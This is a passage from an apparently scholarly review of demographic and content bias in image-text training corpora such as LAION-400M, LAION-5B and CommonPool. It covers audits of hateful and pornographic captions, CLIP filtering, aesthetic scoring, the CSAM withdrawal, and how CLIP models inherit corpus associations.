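For *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed everyday words into LAION-400M's public search page. "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty", "mummy" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") all brought up images from pornographic websites, and so did "big" and "small". Some of the images showed rape, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities. The researchers also tried words such as "CEO", "terrorist" and "best president". They judged these results to be centred on Europe and the English-speaking world, and potentially white supremacist.

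These searches show that the corpus contains such images, but not how many. The page shows only the matches that CLIP ranks closest among 414 million, so "Aunty" could bring up pornography because of an association in CLIP, even if few captions with that word are pornographic. Birhane and colleagues raised this problem and ran a second test without CLIP. They collected every caption containing "Desi" (a word for South Asians), "Latina" or "nun", and counted those with a string such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot" in the caption or the image's web address. These made up 34% of the 34,516 captions for "Desi", 28% of the 37,769 for "Latina" and 16% of the 16,766 for "nun". LAION had estimated that under 1% of the whole corpus was NSFW ("not safe for work").

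The list of strings is crude, and Birhane and colleagues call for better methods. If the search also matched strings inside longer words, "hot" would match "photo", which is common in image addresses, and "adult" would match an advertisement for an adult's nun costume. Birhane and colleagues also give no figure for a comparison word such as "European", so the baseline rate is unclear.

CLIP had rated each LAION image as "unlikely", "unsure" or "NSFW", and these tags allow a rough check of the caption matches. Of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" captions, 79% had images tagged "unlikely". Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the tag is unreliable, but it could also mean that many of the matches were innocent. Matches tagged "unsure" or "NSFW" make up about 18% of all captions for "Latina" and 7% each for "Desi" and "nun", so the finding for "Latina" is the best supported.

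### Hateful captions in a larger corpus

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether hateful text becomes more common as a corpus grows. The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The text classifier pysentimiento, trained to detect misogyny and racism, gave each caption separate scores from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The researchers counted captions with any score above 0.5.

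The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, or about 3 captions in 1,000. The relative increase is 15%, and the samples are large enough that chance is a very unlikely explanation. Birhane and colleagues give a more cautious 12%, comparing the top of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller corpus with the bottom of the interval for the larger one. They suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl the second time, or that its looser CLIP threshold let more of this text through. At these rates, LAION-400M would contain about 1.2 million such captions and LAION-2B-en about 8 million.

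The classifier labels a fairly broad range of text as hate. It scored a headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants at 0.90, and what looks like the title of a pornographic video at 0.97. The study used only this classifier, and Birhane and colleagues say others might give different results.

They also compared the text scores with LAION's NSFW filter, which processes only images. About 6% of the pictures rated unsafe had a hateful caption, against 0.24% of those rated safe. But far more pictures were rated safe, and together with the overall rate, these figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions belong to them. Removing the pictures rated unsafe would therefore leave most of the hateful text in place.

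The study covered only captions, so it shows that one corpus has more hateful text than another, but not which groups appear in the pictures paired with that text.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues set out to label everyone visible in LAION-400M. In September 2022 they could still retrieve 91% of its image-text pairs. A detection program drew about 276 million boxes on the images, one for each person it detected (an appendix gives 267 million). A human checker reviewed 200 images and found no mistakes in 82.5%. The program had boxed something other than a person in 10% and missed someone in 7.5%. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software and people no longer agreed reliably on a person's gender. That left 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

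Girrbach and colleagues trained their own classifiers to label the boxes. For gender, three AI models that accept images each sorted 3 million boxes into male, female, mixed and unclear. The researchers then fine-tuned a SigLIP model on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used it to label the whole corpus. The labels describe how a person looks to others and have no category for non-binary people.

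For race and ethnicity, the team used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern (which includes North African), South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They first searched the captions for country names and related words, such as "Iraq" or "Arab" for Middle Eastern, and took a million boxes for each category. They used a box for training only if all three models assigned it the category its caption suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the boxes in the Black category but only 2.7% in the Latino category, so the classifier learned "Latino" from the small minority whose appearance led all three models to label them Latino. The classifier was right for 87% of the test boxes, but those had passed the same agreement check and were probably easier than average.

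Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. Girrbach and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For race and ethnicity, it was 0.638 between the humans and the classifier and 0.654 between the two humans. If the eight labels (the seven categories and "unclear") were equally common, these kappas would mean agreement on about 68% and 70% of the images.

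The classifier thus agrees with a person almost as often as another person does, but two people disagree on nearly a third of the images. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The labels are therefore unreliable for any one person but can still be useful for comparing large groups, as long as the errors are unrelated to the captions. Gender was easier to label, and neither the humans nor the classifier ever confused men with women, although the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

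Men account for 42% of the boxes, women for 35%, and the rest are mixed or unclear. White people make up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the boxes have no clear race or ethnicity, so White people are at least 56% of the rest. The true share may be higher, because the classifier was more likely to label White people "unclear" than people in other groups.

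Girrbach and colleagues ran the same tools on Conceptual 12M, which Google built without a CLIP filter, and found similar proportions, with somewhat more White people. This suggests that the mix of people depends more on the images and alt text available on the web than on the selection method, although any classifier errors would affect both results.

### Crime words, sentiment and topics

To study crime, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words, such as "murderer", "terrorist", "fraud" and "phishing". They kept the images with a clear gender or race label and compared each group's share of them with its usual share:

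$$\Delta=\frac{\text{group's share of images with crime words}}{\text{group's share of all images}}-1$$

A $\Delta$ of 1, or +100%, means the group appears with crime words twice as often as expected. The figure for men was +57%. If men made up 54% of all images, for example, they would make up about 85% of those with crime words. The table lists the figures by race and ethnicity and some of the topics most strongly associated with each group.

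| Group | Change with crime words | Topics associated with men | Topics associated with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | Islam, firearms, military service | Islam, freedom of religion, archaeology |
| Black | +51% | Basketball, American football, assault | Gymnastics, poverty and hunger, hip hop |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | Fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
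| Latino | +19% | Bullfighting, Lamborghini cars, soccer | Off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| South Asian | +13% | Kabaddi (a contact sport), cricket, Hinduism | Hinduism, kabaddi, traditional dance |
| White | -22% | Men's health, ice hockey, ageing | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |
| East Asian | -22% | Anime, video games, martial arts | Anime, Chinese medicine, school |

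The percentages are hard to compare across groups of different sizes. Men normally make up 54% of the images, so their share can rise by at most 85% before it reaches 100%, and their increase is not far from that limit. If Middle Eastern people made up 4% of the images, an increase of 206% would bring their share to about 12%. White people would still be the largest group in the crime captions, because a fall of 22% from a share of 56% leaves about 44%.

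Girrbach and colleagues write that these results confirm earlier findings, including the 2021 audit of CLIP by Agarwal and colleagues. The results match the audit's for men but not for race, since CLIP gave crime labels to White portraits more often than to Black ones. CLIP was trained on WebImageText, so there is no particular reason to expect its labels to follow the counts in LAION.

Caption sentiment shows a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues used VADER, a program that scores a text from -1 to 1 by looking up the emotional ratings of its words. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women, and the average score was 0.06 for men and 0.12 for women. Captions for Middle Eastern people had the highest negative share, at 40%, and the lowest average score, at 0.03. Those for White and Southeast Asian people had the highest average scores,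 at about 0.11.

Captions for women are more positive on average than captions for men, but also more often hateful. Girrbach and colleagues scored the captions with pysentimiento too, this time across the full corpus, and found higher rates of hateful, targeted and aggressive text for images of women. Many of the captions with the highest hate scores were pornographic. Since the classifier mainly detects hate against women and immigrants, it would miss much of any hate against men.

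The topics in the table come from descriptions of each person that an AI model wrote from the picture, not from the websites' captions. Girrbach and colleagues trained networks called sparse autoencoders to break the embeddings of these descriptions down into recurring features. They matched the features to a list of 2,392 topics and used pointwise mutual information to find the topics that were unusually common for each group. They combined the results of 24 autoencoders to make the rankings more stable.

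Some of the matches are odd. One of the top topics for Southeast Asian people is the programming language Java, evidently in place of the Indonesian island. "Volcanic eruption" ranks third for Black women, which the researchers could not explain. The topics for White people are generic, such as health, ageing and flowers, which Girrbach and colleagues see as a sign that White people are the default in the corpus. The scores for White people are also low, partly because a very large group cannot be heavily over-represented in any topic. The top topic for White men scores 0.62, compared with 2.10 for South Asian men.

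### Why crime words go with some groups

The +206% figure for Middle Eastern people could come from mistakes in the auditors' labels, from real crime and violence, or from which pictures websites choose and how they caption them. CLIP learns from the captions, however poorly they represent the world, but it is not trained on the auditors' labels, so mistakes in those would not affect what it learns.

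Random labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap between White and Middle Eastern people. If the classifier sometimes mislabelled White people as Middle Eastern regardless of the caption, it would mix the two groups and shrink the gap. Mistakes could widen it only if they were more common in pictures of crime or war.

Such mistakes are possible. The classifier's Middle Eastern examples came from images whose captions mention countries such as Iraq and Syria. LAION-400M draws on web pages from 2014 to 2021, a period that included years of war in both countries, so many of these pictures may have been war photographs. The classifier could have learned to treat rubble or camouflage as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, much as the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing. The human check does not rule this out, because Girrbach and colleagues chose its images by predicted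 gender and race, without regard to crime words.

The word list is another source of error. Girrbach and colleagues removed ambiguous words such as "insane" but kept "battery", "warrant" and "assassin". "Battery" can refer to a phone battery, which should not favor any group, but it can also mean an artillery unit, and "warrant" appears in the military rank "warrant officer". Words like these could raise the figure for any group that often appears with soldiers. The result for men does not depend on a few such words, because all but one ("felony") of the 59 crime words common enough to test by gender occurred more often with men. Girrbach and colleagues give no such breakdown for race.

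Men commit most violent crime, so even perfectly accurate captions would link it to men more often than to women. Real differences must therefore explain part of the result for men, but the corpus can't show whether +57% is too high or too low.

For Middle Eastern people, it is unclear which facts to compare the figure with. The category covers people with roots anywhere from Morocco to Iran, wherever they now live, and crime statistics do not group people by how they look to a classifier. The fact that the wars happened does not make the people in the photographs criminals. A caption also describes the whole picture, so one that mentions a terrorist may accompany a photo of a survivor, a doctor or a police officer.

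The AI-written descriptions help separate the content of the pictures from the websites' wording. In the original captions, crime words were about 3.9 times as common for Middle Eastern people as for White people (3.06 divided by 0.78). In the descriptions, which the AI model wrote without the captions, they were about twice as common. This suggests that the pictures differ and that the websites' wording widens the gap. The comparison is rough, though. Crime words appear in only 0.1% to 0.3% of the descriptions, sometimes because the picture contains them as text, and the AI model may be biased.

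The web's portrayal of a region also depends on which pictures are chosen. LAION-400M consists mostly of pairs with English captions. English-language websites are more likely to show a bombing in Iraq than a wedding there, and many ordinary photos from the region have Arabic captions and never enter the corpus. Repetition may add to this, since a widely republished news photo can count many times. Earlier research cited by Birhane and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates.

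Reporting is therefore most likely the main cause of the Middle Eastern result, though the classifier and the word list probably contributed. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by having people label a few hundred of the images with crime captions without seeing the captions.

### Words for sexual identity

In *SoUnD Framework* (2023), Díaz, Dev and colleagues examined LAION-400M captions containing words for sexual identities. They ran a topic classifier on the text and a sexual-content detector on the images. Many of the most common topics for these words were sexual. The same was true of "heterosexuality", whose most common topic was "LGBT Porn", and of the often derogatory word "transsexual".

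The result for "heterosexuality" suggests that the pattern depends on when people use such words. Few people would describe a wedding photo of a man and a woman as heterosexual, and someone posting a photo of two husbands may well write only their names. But pornographic websites have a commercial reason to put a category in every caption. This could also explain part of the result for "Latina". If so, a model would learn to connect the word with pornography even if the corpus contained plenty of ordinary pictures of Latinas, because the captions of those pictures would rarely use it.

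Díaz and colleagues warn that removing sexual content could also remove nearly half the occurrences of some identity words. They suggest adding other examples to make up for the loss, or keeping the sexual text but tagging it so that a model can learn to recognise it without producing it. They call the analysis a toy example and do not report how accurate their classifiers were, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size. The gender labels from Girrbach and colleagues cannot make up for these limitations because they are binary and do not record sexual orientation.

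### The withdrawal and reissue of LAION-5B

In December 2023, a Stanford University investigation found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, matched digital fingerprints of the images against databases of known abuse material, and used classifiers and searches for similar images to find more candidates. He identified many hundreds of known images. These images came from a wide range of sites, including mainstream social media, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The researchers did not view the material themselves, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

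LAION withdrew the corpus on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the corpus with more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations, as well as a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as live. Many of the others probably no longer worked. LAION also removed links from a list of 399 that, according to Human Rights Watch, might expose private information about children.

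The new release has two versions. For the first, LAION removed about 65 million pairs (1.1%) that had both suspicious keywords and an image its filter rated as almost certainly unsafe. For the second, it lowered the threshold to remove most explicit images, removing 176 million pairs (3%) in total. LAION still warns that the corpus can contain disturbing images and advises against using it in commercial products.

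This cleaning dealt with illegal and explicit images. In its announcement, LAION mentions no check for stereotypes in the captions or for the balance between groups, and does not say whose pictures the filters removed. The second version should contain less pornography and therefore fewer captions that connect words like "Latina" with it. But its filter threshold is close to the one in the 2023 audit, where most hateful captions came with pictures that the filter classified as safe, so much of that text probably remains. News photos with crime captions would mostly pass the filter too. The reissue also does not change the OpenCLIP models already trained on the original data.

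In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) examined the first of the two versions. They sampled about a million links, downloaded the 464,161 images that were still available, and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Two face-analysis programs, FairFace and DeepFace, both classified 50% to 60% of the faces as White and most as aged 20 to 39. They differed more on gender, with FairFace classifying 57% to 61% as male and DeepFace more than 70%, a gap far larger than the sampling error of about half a percentage point. The multilingual part of the corpus was slightly more racially diverse than the English part, but had an even larger majority of men.

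Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also measured how often certain traits occur together, using Ducher's Z, which is 0 when two traits are unrelated and 1 when they overlap as much as their frequencies allow. Z was 0.42 for men and angry expressions. If 60% of all faces are male, this means that about 77% of angry faces are male. Women were over-represented among happy faces (Z = 0.19) and among people in their twenties (Z = 0.35).

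The age result is more reliable, because both programs found that women in the corpus tend to be younger than men. The emotion labels all come from a single program, which was right for only 66% of the images in a standard test. If it labels men's faces as angry more readily than women's, it would produce the same pattern in a corpus where men and women are equally angry. The narrow confidence interval that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report, from 0.40 to 0.43, reflects only sampling error and would not reveal this kind of mistake.

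## How automatic filters change who and what is in the corpus

An audit of LAION can examine only the image-text pairs that the filter kept. To see what a filter removes, researchers need the pairs from before filtering, which DataComp published as CommonPool. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Rachel Hong and colleagues used CommonPool and found that filtering with OpenAI's CLIP removed pairs about some groups more often than pairs about others.

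### How CLIP filtering works

A program computes the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each image and its caption, and discards the pair if the similarity is below a threshold. A photo of a dog might score 0.31 with the caption "brown dog on a beach" and 0.17 with "IMG_2041", so a threshold between these scores would keep only the first pair.

The cosine similarity threshold was 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. DataComp instead kept the top 30% of pairs. That corresponds to a threshold of 0.281 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model but 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14, because the two models' cosines have different ranges. Thresholds are therefore comparable only between corpora filtered with the same model.

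Developers choose the cut-off that makes the next model most accurate on benchmarks, which mostly test object recognition. Hong and colleagues point out that a "high-quality" pair therefore means one that helps with those tests.

### How a filter's associations reach the next corpus

The score depends on which words and pictures CLIP learned to associate from WebImageText. If CLIP places "nurse" closer to images of women than to images of men, an accurate caption under a photo of a male nurse will tend to score lower than the same caption under a photo of a female nurse.

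A small difference in scores can greatly change what a filter keeps. In the made-up corpus from the first section, "nurse" was four times as common with women as with men, which corresponds to a cosine gap of 0.014 at a temperature of 0.01. Suppose a model with that gap filters a new crawl containing 800 photos of female nurses and 200 of male nurses, all correctly captioned. The women's pairs score 0.270 on average and the men's 0.256, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. With a threshold of 0.28, the filter keeps about 296 of the women's photos and 42 of the men's. The ratio of women to men rises from 4 to 7, and a model trained on the filtered data would learn a stronger association than the filter had.

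The same thing can happen with subjects that barely appear in a filter's training data. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, note that OpenAI's CLIP is poor at retrieving pictures of things that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. Used as a filter, it would therefore tend to discard good captions about them.

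### Who passed the filter

Hong and colleagues applied the ViT-L/14 filter to the smallest version of CommonPool, reducing it from 12.8 million pairs to 3.84 million. CommonPool doesn't record who is in the pictures, so they inferred groups from the captions, the faces and the websites. They then compared the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

The researchers searched the captions for identity terms listed in an earlier audit of a text corpus, leaving out "black" and "white", which mostly described clothes. Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than captions with other identity terms. Those other captions had a high pass rate, though. For example, captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate.

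The study can't show why the LGBTQ+ captions scored lower. One possibility is that sexual orientation is rarely visible, so "gay man at a bus stop" may match a photo less closely than "man at a bus stop". Another is that the captions come from websites with worse alt text. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the raw data could explain some of their results. Whatever the reason, the filtered corpus contains fewer such captions.

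The effect of a word on whether a caption passed the filter also depended on which gender the caption mentioned. Captions containing "girl", "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they mentioned women, and captions containing "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often if they mentioned men. The nurse example shows the same kind of effect, but the evidence here is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues picked the words with the largest differences from all the common words, some of which appeared in little more than 100 captions. The list for men also includes "Texas" and "comfortable", so chance probably explains part of the differences.

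The researchers ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 100,000 images and analysed the 11,000 in which it detected exactly one face. Rekognition labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards, so the male share of faces rose from about 59% to 62%. Among people under 20, female faces were more common than male faces and passed the filter more often. Above 20 this reversed, and older women passed substantially less often than older men.

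A second method labelled the faces by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. The gender result was similar, with pass rates of 25% for women and 28% for men. Asian faces had the lowest pass rate, followed by White, Latino and Black faces. The rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women. The race labels are less reliable, because the method was right for only 65% of Latino women in a test. They also come from CLIP, so labelling mistakes could be related to the filter's scores.

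The differences by language were much larger. English captions made up 35.5% of the pool, and 48% of them passed. Since 30% of all captions passed, about 20% of the other captions must have passed, and the English share must have risen to about 57%. Pairs from Western countries' web domains also passed more often than those from elsewhere. Much of that gap comes from language, because OpenAI's CLIP learned from English text. Among English captions alone, the regional differences were smaller, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates.

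### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for cases where a filter removes, at a higher rate, groups that were already rare in the unfiltered data. If a group's share of the pool is $s$, its pass rate is $r$ and everyone else's is $q$, its share after filtering is

$$s'=\frac{s\,r}{s\,r+(1-s)\,q}$$

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pairs in a pool belong to a group. A filter that keeps 20% of those and 30% of the other 950 leaves 10 pairs from the group and 285 others. The group's share falls from 5% to 3.4% (10 of 295). It would have stayed at 5% if the filter had kept 30% of both.

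In CommonPool, the filter favored the more common groups for gender overall and for language, but not for race. Rarer languages generally had lower pass rates. White faces made up two-thirds of the total by the CLIP-based labels, but they passed less often than Black and Latino faces.

Exclusion amplification makes a group rarer but doesn't necessarily change which words appear with it. The loss also doesn't necessarily grow with each new model. Suppose a model trained on the 295 pairs filters a fresh crawl in which the group again makes up 5%. The group's share falls below 3.4% only if the new model's scores disadvantage it more than the old model's did. This is plausible because the new model has learned from fewer examples of the group, but Hong and colleagues tested only one round of filtering.

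### Stock photos and what the safety filter missed

Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, about 20 percentage points above the next category. Most of the 20 individual sites with the highest rates sold stock photos or other goods, and one was Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets. Large American and British news sites also had above-average pass rates, although the rate for news sites as a whole was below average.

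Stock photographers stage scenes to match what customers search for, so their captions tend to fit their pictures. A filter that favors these pairs may also favor stock photographers' ideas of what a nurse or a chief executive looks like. Hong and colleagues did not test this. They were more concerned about copyright, because stock photo sites sell many of the images under licence.

They also checked for sexual content that had survived CommonPool's safety filters. Of about 400,000 pairs, 4,104 came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as pornographic, violent or extremist. The researchers read the English captions from these sites and found 211 that were sexually explicit. The CLIP filter kept 11 of them. At the same rates, all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool would include nearly 7 million explicit captions, and about 350,000 would remain after CLIP filtering, though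 the second estimate is based on only 11 captions and could easily be off by half. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search left out other websites, other languages and the pictures themselves.

CLIP kept only 5% of the explicit captions, compared with 30% of all pairs. It therefore removed most of what the safety filter had missed, although OpenAI did not design it to do so. It was less effective against the websites as a whole, keeping 25% of their pairs.

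### Filtering for beauty

Some developers also filter images by how attractive they are. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small neural network that takes an image's CLIP embedding and predicts how people would rate the picture from 1 to 10. Developers mainly use it to select data for image generators, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on images chosen this way.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.2 billion LAION images with English captions and a quality score of at least 4.5. About 625,000 of them reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Captions in this top group mentioned women more often than expected by chance, and men and LGBTQ+ people less often. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20 and "transgender" in 9. Captions mentioning Christians,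 Hindus and Buddhists were over-represented, while those mentioning Jews and Muslims were under-represented.

Unlike a CLIP filter, the predictor receives only the image, so the difference must come from the pictures and not from the word "woman" in a caption. The predictor may score women's appearance more highly, or people may write "woman" more often under carefully lit portraits, and the caption counts are consistent with both explanations.

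Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Nearly a third were by two Japanese artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces an "imperial gaze", a way of judging art by white Western taste.

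The museum's scores only partly support this, because they also depend heavily on the type of object. Greek and Roman art also had no image above 6.5, and its median score of 4.29 was the lowest of any department. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Photographs of statues, bowls and masks score poorly wherever the objects come from. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the result.

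The bias toward realism is clearer in WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly Western works. The predictor gave a score of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, but to only one of 762 works by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached that score.

The predictor was trained on 428,632 rated images. About 60% were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language photo contest site, with a median of 201 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings. The remaining 6% were logos and similar images rated by 18 volunteers. Most pictures in these last two sets had a single rating. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor on his own and said he gave the three sets equal weight because that suited his "subjective taste". This training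 data is consistent with the predictor's preference for realistic photographs, but Taylor and colleagues did not retrain the predictor on other people's ratings to test whether that preference would change.

### Faces or picture quality?

Mingyang Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested the LAION predictor and three other scorers on edited photographs. Xu took 210 real portraits and made the skin lighter or darker by up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. The LAION predictor gave roughly its highest scores to the unedited portraits, and its scores fell in both directions, whereas a scorer that favored light skin would have given higher scores as the skin got lighter. The scores fell slightly less for lighter skin, but this difference (0.032) was less than half the general penalty for editing (0.074).

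Xu then changed the lightness of everything except the skin. The penalty was about the same, at 0.81 times the penalty for changing the skin (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19). Blurring the whole picture lowered the score about six times as much as changing the skin. The predictor therefore seems to penalise edits in general, which Xu calls a fidelity preference. Of the other three scorers, PickScore mostly behaved the same way, although strong blurring raised its score, and the remaining two showed no consistent fidelity preference.

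On AI-generated faces, the LAION predictor appeared to favor darker skin. The effect was more than six times as large as the one on real faces and in the opposite direction. Xu attributes this mainly to how the image generator renders different skin tones, so an audit using only generated faces would have found a strong bias that doesn't appear in real photos.

The two audits' measurements don't conflict, although their titles suggest a contradiction. Taylor and colleagues counted which existing images score highly, while Xu tested how the score changes when one feature of an image changes. Xu states that the experiment can't confirm or contest the findings about captions mentioning women or LGBTQ+ people, the ranking of art, or the people who rated the training images.

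Taylor and colleagues interpret the scores differently from Xu. They see the caption result as a "male gaze" learned from the predictor's makers, while Xu describes the main effect as a response to image fidelity. Neither audit settles the question for gender, because Taylor and colleagues did not compare women and men in otherwise similar pictures and Xu did not vary gender.

The skin-tone experiment is good evidence against a strong direct preference for light skin. But a filter chooses between photographs of different people, and Xu compared each portrait only with edited copies of itself. If unedited portraits of one group scored a point below those of another, this comparison would not reveal it. Skin lightness is also only one feature that people associate with race.

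Xu cites support from Taylor and colleagues, who found that the predictor measures photorealism. But photorealism differs from fidelity in Xu's sense. An unedited photo of a Picasso has perfect fidelity, yet the predictor gives it a low score.

### The case for filtering

Much of the raw data is poor. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, in which 10.9% of the images with alt text had uninformative text, such as "blank". Such pairs use up training time and teach a model little or nothing useful.

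Filtering can make a model more accurate with less data. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) describes a filter that selects image-text pairs by how specific their captions are. The filter raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 to 8 percentage points while keeping a quarter of the pairs, although the average over 38 tasks hardly changed. On its own, it did not beat selection by CLIP score, a very strong baseline.

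The benefit of filtering depends on how long the model trains. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained small models on a pool of 11.5 million image-text pairs, with and without OpenAI's CLIP filter. After a short run, models trained on the filtered data averaged 15.8% over 38 tasks, compared with 13.5% for the unfiltered data. After a run eight times as long, the filtered data gave the lower average, 17.3% compared with 19.0%. In a longer run, the model sees the filtered pairs many times and has less left to learn from them.

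*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison at Google. One model was trained on 5 billion English pairs that had passed a CLIP filter, and another on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. After a billion training examples, the error rate on ImageNet was 31.2% for the filtered data and 34.7% for the unfiltered data. After 30 billion, the rates were 23.9% and 24.3%, so most of the advantage of filtering had disappeared.

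The model trained on filtered data did worse on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects and landmarks from around the world. Both sets of captions were in English, so language does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues found the same drawback with a filter they had trained on their own multilingual web data, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's model. Any filter that scores how well a caption fits its picture may give low scores to things that were rare in its training data.

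A developer can also keep every pair. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool but gave pairs that passed CLIP's filter twice the weight. In the long run it reached 9.8% on ImageNet, compared with 9.0% for the plain pool and 7.3% for the filtered pairs alone. Their models were small, and they did not measure the effect on groups of people. In the example of 1,000 pairs, though, the group that fell from 5% to 3.4% under ordinary filtering would fall only to 4.6%, or 60 of 1,295 weighted pairs.

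## How closely a model's associations follow its corpus

Audits show what a corpus contains, and filtering studies show what a filter removes, but neither shows that a model learned its associations from the captions in that corpus. To test that, researchers have compared corpora and models word by word, and have retrained models on altered corpora.

### A match for seven occupations

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, compiled 374 words on topics such as crime, occupation and religion, a list they call So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy). They first tested the models by turning each word into a caption, such as "a photo of a homemaker", and retrieving the 100 FairFace portraits closest to it. FairFace is balanced by race and gender, so a model without associations should return a mixed set. For "homemaker", more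 than half the portraits retrieved by a large OpenCLIP model showed Indian women. For "terrorist", CLIP retrieved mostly Middle Eastern men.

To find the source of the occupational stereotypes, the researchers then counted the LAION-400M captions that contained both a gendered pronoun and one of seven occupations. The captions had a gender skew in the same direction as the model's. Female pronouns made up 72% of the total for "maid", 69% for "nurse", 66% for "housekeeper", 44% for "assistant", 33% for "farmer", 32% for "porter" and 26% for "CEO".

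This is weak evidence that the model learned the stereotypes from these captions. Hamidieh and colleagues picked the seven words because CLIP already associated them with stereotypes, so the count can't show whether captions for other words have a more even mix of pronouns. A pronoun may also refer to someone else, such as the nurse's patient. The audited OpenCLIP model was trained on LAION-2B, not LAION-400M. And pronouns don't indicate race, so the count can't explain the results for "homemaker" and "terrorist".

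The main difficulty is that almost any large collection of English text, presumably including WebImageText, would probably link nurses with women. A model's associations could therefore match LAION's even if the model had never been trained on LAION. The researchers call this part of their study a proof of concept.

### Testing about 2,600 words

Girrbach and colleagues ran a much broader test, using 2,261 words, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from a list of social categories that Douglas Guilbeault and others had used to study image search. They added 356 words from So-B-IT. Each word had to occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions.

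For each word, the researchers collected the images whose captions contain it and kept those showing only men or only women. They measured bias in the corpus as the share of these images that show women, which would be 80% for "nurse" in the made-up corpus from the first section. They measured bias in the model as $d(c)$, the standardised difference defined in the same section, which is positive when a word lies closer to images of women.

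If the model's associations simply follow the captions, words with a high share of women should also have a high $d$. Girrbach and colleagues call this first-order bias transfer, in which the model's association rises linearly with how often the word and the group occur together. Ramos and colleagues use "bias transfer" for a later step, when bias passes from a CLIP model to the systems built on it.

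For an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the correlation between the two measures was 0.84 when the probe images came from the same corpus, and 0.75 and 0.80 with two outside sets. The squares of these correlations are the shares of the variation that a straight line explains, given in the first section as 71%, 57% and 64%. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, though the fit was looser for the So-B-IT words. Many of those words are adjectives, and "rich" in a caption may describe a cake rather than the woman holding it.

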